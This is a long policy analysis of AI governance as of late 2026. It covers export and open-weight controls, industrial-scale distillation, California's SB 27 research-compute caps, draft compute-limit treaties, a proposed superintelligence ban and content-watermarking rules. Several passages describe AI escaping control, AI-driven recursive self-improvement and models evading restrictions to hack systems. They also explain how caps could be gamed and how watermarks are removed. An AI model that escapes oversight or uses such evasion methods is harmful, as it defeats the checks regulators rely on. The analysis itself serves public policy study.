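Leaking the file over an engineer's connection limited to 10 kilobytes per second would take more than seven months. This limit is a sensible response to how easily the file can be copied, because it gives the owner time to notice a leak. But a thief who first compressed the file to 50 gigabytes would need only about two months. The limit also cannot be applied to a popular chatbot, which has to send far more than 13 kilobytes of text every second.

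These conditions ended with the export control. They should have been kept, since they addressed theft directly and did not depend on which countries the US government considered partners. An export rule was also poorly suited to imposing them, because it can do little about a developer that keeps weights in California without adequate security.

### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has a duty to guard them, and officials have nobody to enforce a transfer rule against. Suppose 50,000 people download a model before officials learn that it gives useful help with biological weapons. Officials could make the developer take the file off its website, but every downloader could still run it and pass it on. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after developers lose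 control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is one possible chokepoint, but a weak one for a model whose compressed version is 50 gigabytes, because that fits in the memory of a single H100.

A law could instead require a licence before publication. Developers of open models have strong grounds to object, and BIS agreed with much of their argument in 2025. Small research groups use open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies use them to build products outside the leading laboratories' expertise, such as specialised translation tools. Governments can examine an open model without asking the developer's permission. BIS observed that only the developer, people who negotiate access with it, and people who steal the weights can use a closed model's weights directly.

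In reply to these objections, BIS found that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now", partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and said the government would keep watching. This is reasonable, but it means the case for free publication gets weaker as open models improve. And if a government waits for proof of serious danger before restricting publication, it will be too late to restrict the model that provides the proof.

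Open developers can also object on constitutional grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The precedent may not extend to weights, because nobody can read an argument in 100 billion numbers the way people can read source code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. That would be prudent, since a court could otherwise strike down the system when officials needed it.

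### Capability that leaves through the answers

Even a perfectly secured weight file does not stop a model's abilities from spreading, because a competitor can buy access to the model and train a student model on its answers, a method called distillation. The 2025 rule deliberately left such access unrestricted so that foreign customers could benefit from American models. The distillation clause in 4E091 could have brought a student model's weights under control, but it did not restrict the collection of answers.

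In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale": DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

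The companies reportedly hid their requests by spreading them across cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. The agencies advised American developers to watch for unusual patterns of use, share what they found, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. However, a developer that mistakes an honest customer for a distiller will be selling that customer worse answers without saying so.

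China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Its commerce ministry said that distillation was a neutral technique which American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times). The agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to its scale, the disguised access and the breach of the developers' terms of use, which the commerce ministry's defence of the technique does not address.

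The two sides also disagree about how important distillation was. NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development and say it made their work much faster and cheaper. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. The commerce ministry gives distillation no special role, describing it as common practice among developers worldwide. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories, but that neither disclosure measures the role of distillation across China's AI sector.

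The advisory is better evidence that distillation took place than of how much it contributed. Some of its details are also imprecise. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates still would not quite fit.

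The volume of distilled data is also a poor measure of how much it contributed to a model. If a developer trained the imaginary model on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers as well as its 15 trillion ordinary tokens, the answers would make up less than 0.1 per cent of the training data, and the developer would still have needed the chips and data for the rest. But answers that show how to reason through a problem or use software tools can improve a model far more per token than ordinary web text. A convincing estimate would compare models trained with and without the distilled data, but the companies that could run that comparison have little reason to publish it.

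At that volume, the distillation clause in 4E091 would not have applied, because the answers would have accounted for far less than 10 per cent of the training operations. Lowering the percentage would not have helped much, because the student model's weights would already be in China. If the developer published the weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba have for many of their models, they would also have been exempt.

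## Rules on internal use and AI research

Export controls on weights don't affect a developer that keeps the weights in its own country and uses the model there. Before any customer uses the model, the developer can have thousands of copies write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next one. If the model is better at AI research than its predecessor, its successor may arrive sooner and be better still. A duty triggered by public release begins after much of that work is done, and never applies to a model the company doesn't release.

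### What existing law reaches

California's SB 53 already covers part of this period by requiring large frontier developers to send the state summaries of the risk from internal use. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. But the risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and the incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

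A developer could therefore hand most of its research to a new model and have little to report, as long as it foresaw no such incident. SB 53 also gives the state no power to stop the work. Mowshowitz notes that California's AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in itself.

In the EU, the duties on models depend on the provider "placing" a model on the market. The European Commission interprets this to include models used only inside the company if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. An online marketplace that trained its own model and used it to decide which sellers to suspend would probably have to comply, even if its customers never used the model directly.

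A laboratory that uses a model only to design a better one is a harder case. The laboratory could argue that the model is not essential to any product, because customers will only use its successor. The Commission could answer that the successor would not exist without the original model. The Commission's guidance does not bind the courts, so the question is open.

### The November 2026 recommendations

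Neither law limits how quickly a company may use AI to improve AI. California's November 2026 report recommended both a power to set such a limit and independent testing at every stage.

Testing and capping deal with different problems. A test can show that a particular model is too dangerous to use, even inside the company. But even if every model passes, new ones could arrive so quickly that the testers fall behind.

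The Governor of California's summary describes recursive self-improvement as AI designing its own successor "without human input". A rule that applied this definition literally would take effect very late, because it would not cover a laboratory where AI agents did 95 per cent of the research and a person approved each training run. The report also calls for transparency into automated AI research, which could at least show officials how close a company was to meeting the definition.

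### SB 27's two limits

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would not wait for full automation. Lifland and colleagues, whose AI Futures Project supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors, describe two limits that would apply to the largest developers from 1 April 2027:

- **Research cap.** A developer could spend no more than a set percentage of its computing power on frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
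- **Waiting period.** For a set time after a frontier model's weights last changed, the developer could train it further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to frontier designs or training.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank.

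Suppose the Legislature set a three-month waiting period, and a developer finished training a model on 1 May. The developer could sell access immediately, but its engineers could not have the model write training code for its successor until 1 August. If they changed the weights in July to fix a fault, the period would start again for the corrected version, so they would want to keep an unaltered copy for research. A model that learned continuously from its users would never become eligible for research use.

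*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) includes both ideas. A week before it appeared, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

The cap would have its strongest effect at the start. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that devotes 66 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable. Capping that share at 15 per cent would cut the computing power used for this work by more than three-quarters. But because the cap limits only the share, the amount would return to its original level in a little over two years if the company doubled its total computing power every year.

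In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway cycle of AI improving AI) by a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year is too short to make the transition safe. They want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

A waiting period would matter more once AI did most of the research, because progress would then depend heavily on which model the company could use. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking internal use over capping research computing. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post responding to Hubinger, argues that caps are about as good or slightly better, and that ideally the two would be combined, as they are in SB 27.

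### Coverage, reports and penalties

SB 27 would apply to any "very large frontier developer". The term covers a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

These developers would have to publish "frontier visibility reports" on their models' capabilities and on how they divide their computing power. The reports would include staff surveys on matters such as how much AI speeds up their work. According to Newsweek, the computing breakdown would be monthly.

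From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could add its own limits by restricting research computing, delaying internal use, or making developers devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risk. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, an AI-assisted summary of Becker's announcement.

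Mowshowitz reads the bill as also allowing limits on how fast capability itself grows, which would require some way to measure capability. OpenAI has proposed using pre-training loss, the model's prediction error after its first large training run. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes three objections from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. First, reinforcement learning has brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Second, a developer can make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. Kaplan still considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute, which SB 27 uses to decide what models it covers.

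Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, by seeking court orders and fines. The maximum fine for each violation, for each day, would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 0.1 per cent would mean up to $20 million a day. If the Legislature chose a tiny percentage, the $1 million figure would apply, and a year of one continuous violation would cost at most $365 million, which a laboratory with a research budget of several billion dollars might decide to pay.

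### How the counting method changes the share

Dean and Larsen suggest that a company calculate its research share by logging every job, converting the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sorting the jobs by purpose. They would count as research any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Of the 66 per cent in their example, 2 percentage points come from serving customers whose conversations the company later uses in training.

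Suppose the cap is 30 per cent and a developer called Cedar has 60,000 older chips and 40,000 newer ones. Of the older chips, 50,000 do frontier research, 5,000 do safety work and 5,000 are idle. All the newer chips serve customers. A newer chip has twice the peak speed of an older one in 16-bit arithmetic, or four times if each chip uses its fastest number format.

If Cedar counts every chip equally, research takes 50,000 of 100,000, or 50 per cent. If it counts peak 16-bit operations, each newer chip counts double:

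50,000 / (60,000 + 2 × 40,000) ≈ 36 per cent

With each chip's fastest format, each newer chip counts four times:

50,000 / (60,000 + 4 × 40,000) ≈ 23 per cent

Cedar could also count the operations its chips actually perform. Suppose research and safety jobs reach 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak but customer service reaches only 10 per cent, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for memory. In units of one older chip at full speed, research then performs 20,000, safety work 2,000 and customer service 8,000:

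20,000 / 30,000 ≈ 67 per cent

| What Cedar counts | Research share | Within a 30% cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, all chips | 50% | No |
| Chip-hours, without idle chips | 53% | No |
| Peak 16-bit operations | 36% | No |
| Peak operations in each chip's fastest format | 23% | Yes |
| Operations actually performed | 67% | No |

Cedar's chips do the same work in every row. Lifland and colleagues warn that SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, which gives developers with the widest mix of chips the most freedom. The Legislature could prescribe one method, including how to treat idle chips. Cedar could still relabel some of its research as safety work. Relabelling 5,000 chips this way would lower its share of chip-hours from 50 to 45 per cent.

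### Weaknesses its supporters see

Lifland and colleagues worry most about smaller models. Neither limit covers models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less, so a developer could use those for its research. The imaginary model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, could start work on its successor the day its training ended. They think training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below the threshold can probably beat the older, larger models a developer could use after waiting several months.

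The $1 billion test has a similar gap because it counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. The bill would not cover a company that spent $900 million on research on those models and $2 billion on smaller ones.

They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models, and the case for doing so is strong. Other laws can use a compute threshold to exempt small firms, but SB 27 already does that with its spending test. The exemption mainly gives a company that spends billions on frontier research a way to avoid the rule.

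Outsourcing would be harder to prevent. A startup could pay for access to a laboratory's newest model and use it for AI research immediately, without adding to the laboratory's capped share. The laboratory might then buy the startup or license its results. To prevent this, the state would have to require developers to find out what their customers were doing, which cloud companies already struggle to do with their own customers.

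The waiting period also needs clearer terms. An engineer might ask a new model to fix a bug in the software that feeds data to a training run. The fix could save an hour or make every later run 5 per cent faster, and the engineer may not know which in advance. Lifland and colleagues think the definition is good but may need to be more specific before the state can enforce it.

Independent verification of the reports would start only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic accounting method would fail against a company trying to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. The state may need time to approve auditors, although Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track two recent laws that would help, one on independent verification organisations and one creating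 a register of AI auditors. The bill could still let officials inspect a developer's records from the first day.

Finally, the limits may come too late. One member of the AI Futures Project thinks there is about an even chance that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would begin. The other authors expect it somewhat later that year.

### The case against the bill

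No leading developer was known to have published a detailed case against SB 27 by 9 December, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had welcomed it. But there are serious objections, some of which its supporters acknowledge.

Some people who like AB 1 are unsure about a cap based on shares. Mowshowitz mentions that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, has mixed feelings about SB 27 for this reason. One problem is that the cap treats companies differently according to how many customers they have. Suppose Birch, the imaginary laboratory with billions from investors but few customers, uses 90 per cent of its computing power for research. Under a 30 per cent cap, it would have to give up two-thirds of that research, or triple its computing power and find customers for the rest. A company with a billion users might already comply. The cap would be hardest on new laboratories, even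 though they may be no more dangerous than established ones.

Mowshowitz expects critics to call both California bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they claim to restrain. The reply is that the restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, which would be worse off. That is a good answer for small firms the bill doesn't cover, but it doesn't help Birch, which would be covered and competing with much larger companies.

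Another objection is that American developers would slow down while Chinese ones continued. In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues replied that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. That slowdown would make China less likely to catch up quickly, but the United States could still lose its lead. Whether it would depends on how much Chinese progress comes from American models, which the two governments dispute.

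Officials could also set the limits badly. A year ago, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill because he feared the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away. Someone who thinks it is ten years away could reasonably oppose the bill, since it would delay useful research for years to prevent something that was not about to happen. Much of the disagreement over SB 27 comes from different forecasts of when self-improving AI will arrive.

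Critics could also prefer the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's proposal that developers make a model public before using it for their own research. This would stop them from building up a secret lead, and the public would learn about new abilities sooner. Mowshowitz fears that the incentives would be too perverse, because a laboratory eager to use its new model would have a reason to release it early, even if it was not yet safe.

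### Status in December 2026

SB 27 is one of 21 AI measures that California legislators introduced on 7 December, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz reports that another of the measures, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. This is apparently the temporary halt to self-improving AI that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes.

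The Legislature begins work in earnest on 4 January 2027, as White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. That leaves less than three months before the limits are due to start. Californian laws normally take effect the January after they pass, and an earlier start generally requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Newsom planned to issue an executive order in the week of 7 December so that agencies could prepare for some of the AI safety bills before they passed. But Becerra will be governor by the time any of the bills reaches a vote.

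Congress could also override a state limit on research computing. The draft Great American AI Act's override of state laws seems to cover such a limit even more clearly than it covers AB 1.

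## Proposals to forbid training above a set size

SB 27 would slow a company's research but let it train a model of any size. Other proposals would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and mistakes in setting that amount would be serious. A ban that covered a harmless model would keep everyone from having it, while a reporting rule would only require some paperwork from the developer. If the ban is meant to prevent a catastrophe, one dangerous model trained below the limit could defeat its purpose.

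*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such a ban and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement article by article, with suggested numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

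### The training limits

| Training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The imaginary model with 100 billion parameters, just under the EU's threshold, would be at nine times the limit. DeepSeek could not legally repeat the training of its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers could not lower their totals by choosing a different number format, because the draft counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

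The separate limit on post-training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could forbid large improvements to them. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, the limit is a fixed amount, 10^23 FLOP. That allows about 3 per cent more training on a model the size of V3 but only 0.1 per cent more on one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos found that some narrow skills take less training than the limit allows. The article on training has no rule for adding together several runs on the same model.

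For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to give a new international body access to all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the international body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but either the United States or China could veto the exception. A dispute between the two countries could therefore block a harmless diagnostic model meant for a British hospital.

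Heim and Koessler argued that compute is too crude a measure to have more than minor, provisional consequences, but Scher and colleagues would use it for a drastic one, a ban on training above a set size. They would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They set the limit low because they think allowing a dangerous model would be far worse than forbidding many useful ones. They also cite expert estimates that put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. The low limit is reasonable to someone who accepts that figure, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred thousand would mainly see the lost medicines and research.

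### Registering the chips

A limit on training is hard to enforce if inspectors have to rely on developers' own figures, so the draft also covers hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Chips would count as one group if they are in the same place, are joined by very fast links, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

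Governments would have 120 days to find these groups and register the location, type and number of their chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, to stop anyone from reporting chips as scrapped and using them elsewhere.

Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they could not rule out banned training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Checks built into the chips might eventually replace some inspections.

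### How long sixteen chips would take

Someone with 16 unregistered H100s could still try to train a banned model in secret. The time this would take is:

time = training limit / (number of chips × speed × utilisation)

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips reach 50 per cent of that speed, which they call realistic but optimistic:

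10^24 / (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The same chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin. Under the draft, some people could therefore train small models without permission, but it would be impractical for them to reach the size at which training is banned.

The result depends as much on the chip limit as on the training limit. With the same speed and utilisation, larger groups would get there much sooner:

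| H100s in the group | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How hard the group is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |

The last column follows the judgement of Scher and colleagues. Inspection would be much easier if registration started at 1,000 chips, but a secret developer could then reach the banned amount of training in 12 days. Negotiators therefore have to set the chip limit and the training limit together. If they raised the chip limit tenfold, to 160, they would also have to raise the training limit to 10^25 operations for a secret run to take two years.

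The draft's limits work together well for new models but less well for existing ones. Sixteen chips could exceed the 10^23 limit on post-training in 73 days. The memory limit would make this difficult for the largest open models, but smaller ones would fit easily within it. Scher and colleagues say the chip limit might have to be lowered to eight, which would still allow a banned post-training run in about five months.

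A developer could also hide ten groups of 16 chips in different cities. The chips would cost about $5 million and would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if they could work together with no loss of efficiency. The draft would treat them as a single group, but inspectors would first have to find them, relying on records of chip sales, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

An open violation would be much faster. A government that left the agreement with 100,000 registered H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The register would help other countries notice, but they would have little time to impose sanctions or disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues considered this risk and still chose to let countries keep their chips so that people could keep using existing models. The coalition could limit annual chip production to stop countries from stockpiling them.

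### Better algorithms and the limits on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two years, a developer would need only 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a capability that once took 10^24, and 16 chips could finish the training in 81 days instead of two years. To restore the original margin, the coalition would have to cut both limits ninefold, banning training above 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and requiring registration at fewer than two chips. A year later, the registration limit would have to fall below a single H100.

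Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. The computation needed for training could also fall suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it to about a seventh.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It would cover research that advances towards superintelligence, including better training algorithms, or that would make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors might also find a forbidden method in the code for a declared training run.

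The proposal describes restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but its calculations show why the agreement would not last long without such restrictions. The restrictions would also be the hardest part for governments to check, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval.

AI could do some of that research. The draft lets people keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would no longer be safe if a model could substantially automate AI development. AI is closer to that point than it was when they wrote. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per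 cent five months earlier. An agreement signed now would probably also need to limit the use of some existing models.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban systems based on what they can do rather than the size of their training. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

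The bill defines superintelligence broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that came out before the bill's text, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill itself as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Both versions also cover AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The draft agreement has a similar definition, but uses it only to state the goal, and the number of operations determines what is illegal.

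The bill would also ban "precursors", which are systems with a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six such characteristics, and the first is the ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, and prison sentences could reach 20 years in some cases.

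Reason argues that this would outlaw systems already in use. It bases this on the sponsors' own press release, where they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six traits.

The sponsors do not seem to have published a direct answer by early December. A week before the article, Casar had called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which might win Republican support, but he had also pointed to the existing bill to explain how such a ban would work. The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop today's leading developers, since they also want a pause. That would defend the ban on developing such systems better than the ban on possessing them, because a pause would leave existing models in use, while a ban on possession could criminalize people who had lawfully downloaded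 one.

Another critic, Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban by one country, but sees a case for a temporary pause and supports an AI agency. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Other countries could continue development until the government reached one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

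### A number or a trait

A developer knows before a training run whether it will exceed 10^24 FLOP, but might find one of the bill's banned traits only by testing the finished model. By then, the developer would already have broken the law. The bill also penalizes recklessness, so a developer would have to guess how much risk of producing such a model a court would tolerate.

Experts already disagree about the first trait. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In response to such readings, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is different from automating the whole research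 process, and he expects people to remain a bottleneck. A court could accept all this evidence and still not know whether a model can "greatly accelerate" research. Scher and colleagues note that arms-control treaties often use numerical caps to avoid this kind of dispute.

A ban based on a model's traits is harder to avoid through better engineering than a limit on training computation. A developer who reached the same ability with a tenth of the computation could fall below a numerical limit, but the bill would still apply. It would also cover a small model distilled from a larger one. However, a developer could avoid discovering a trait by testing for it badly, while hiding a large training run would require hiding the chips too.

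Both approaches would ban some harmless systems. A compute limit would stop a huge weather model unless its developer got an exception. The first precursor trait could cover any very good programming assistant, even one that a bank used only for its payroll software, because the bill refers to what a system can do. Programming assistants are far more common than huge weather models, so wrongly banning them would affect many more people.

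Narayanan suggests regulating the closed loop in which AI improves itself without people, and thinks this would be easier to regulate than either compute or superintelligence. Such a law would not cover the bank's assistant, because it would depend on how a developer used a system. Casar's narrower bill could take this approach, but it would need a definition that a company could not avoid by having one employee approve each step. According to Reason, the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

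## Rules on products and their outputs

A legislature can attach duties to what reaches the public, such as an image, an app or a service, rather than to training. Officials can then examine the product or output that might cause harm without estimating how much computation went into it. China and the EU have both attached duties to AI-generated content, and the EU has also extended its law on defective products to software.

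### Who must mark AI-generated content

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer AI generation services must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata with the provider's name or code, a reference number for the content and a statement that it is AI-generated.

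Chinese platforms have to look for these labels. If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader says that AI made the content, it marks the content as possibly AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated content.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duties to mark and label AI output between providers and deployers. The provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read, and must give people a way to detect the mark. A deployer must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

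| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Provider, in metadata; watermark encouraged | Provider, by any method that meets the Act's standards |
| Visible label | Provider, on content that could mislead | Deployer, on deepfakes and some published text |
| Platforms | Must check for labels and inform viewers | Encouraged to preserve marks |
| Private people who post AI content | Must declare it | No duty to label it |

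The EU duties began on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers do not have to mark corrected spelling, translations or computer code, but they must mark AI-written summaries. The guidelines also confirm that someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity has no duty to label it. This leaves a large gap, because individuals can spread a deepfake as widely as companies can.

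China's rules cover that gap and apply on the platforms where most people see the content. But they require those platforms to inspect every upload, and a mistaken "suspected" label could discredit a genuine photograph.

### How marks work and how well they survive

Providers can show that they comply with Article 50 by following a voluntary code of practice published in June 2026. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the code requires signatories to use at least two layers of marking where necessary, on the grounds that no single technique meets all the Act's requirements. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes the usual pair as signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens does not need a watermark.

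Metadata is easy to read, and its digital signature shows whether anyone has altered it. But a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata. A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. For example, an image generator can make tiny changes to the pixels in a secret pattern that a detector can find.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so its watermark has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described one method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model writes each token, a secret rule based on the previous token puts part of the vocabulary, for example half, on a "green" list. The model then favours green tokens where several would fit. In unmarked text of *T* tokens, about half should be green by chance, so a detector measures how far the actual count exceeds that:

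z = (green tokens − T/2) / (√T / 2)

If 150 of 200 tokens are green, z is 50 / 7.07, or about 7.1. Chance produces a z above 4 only about three times in 100,000, so a detector could safely use 4 as its threshold. If someone then rewrites the text and leaves half of the model's choices intact, about 125 tokens will be green, z will fall to 3.5, and the detector will miss the text. If the text had 1,000 tokens and the same share survived, z would still be 7.9, which is why very short texts are poor candidates for watermarking.

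The same research group found this pattern in experiments for *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). After people paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. A rewritten product review would be too short to detect, though a rewritten essay might still be long enough.

Image watermarks survive ordinary editing much better than deliberate attack. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added noise to marked images and had an AI model reconstruct them. This removed one particularly resilient watermark from 93–99 per cent of the images, while the conventional attacks they tried removed it from no more than 3 per cent. Marking will therefore help most with people who pass on AI images without trying to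 deceive anyone.

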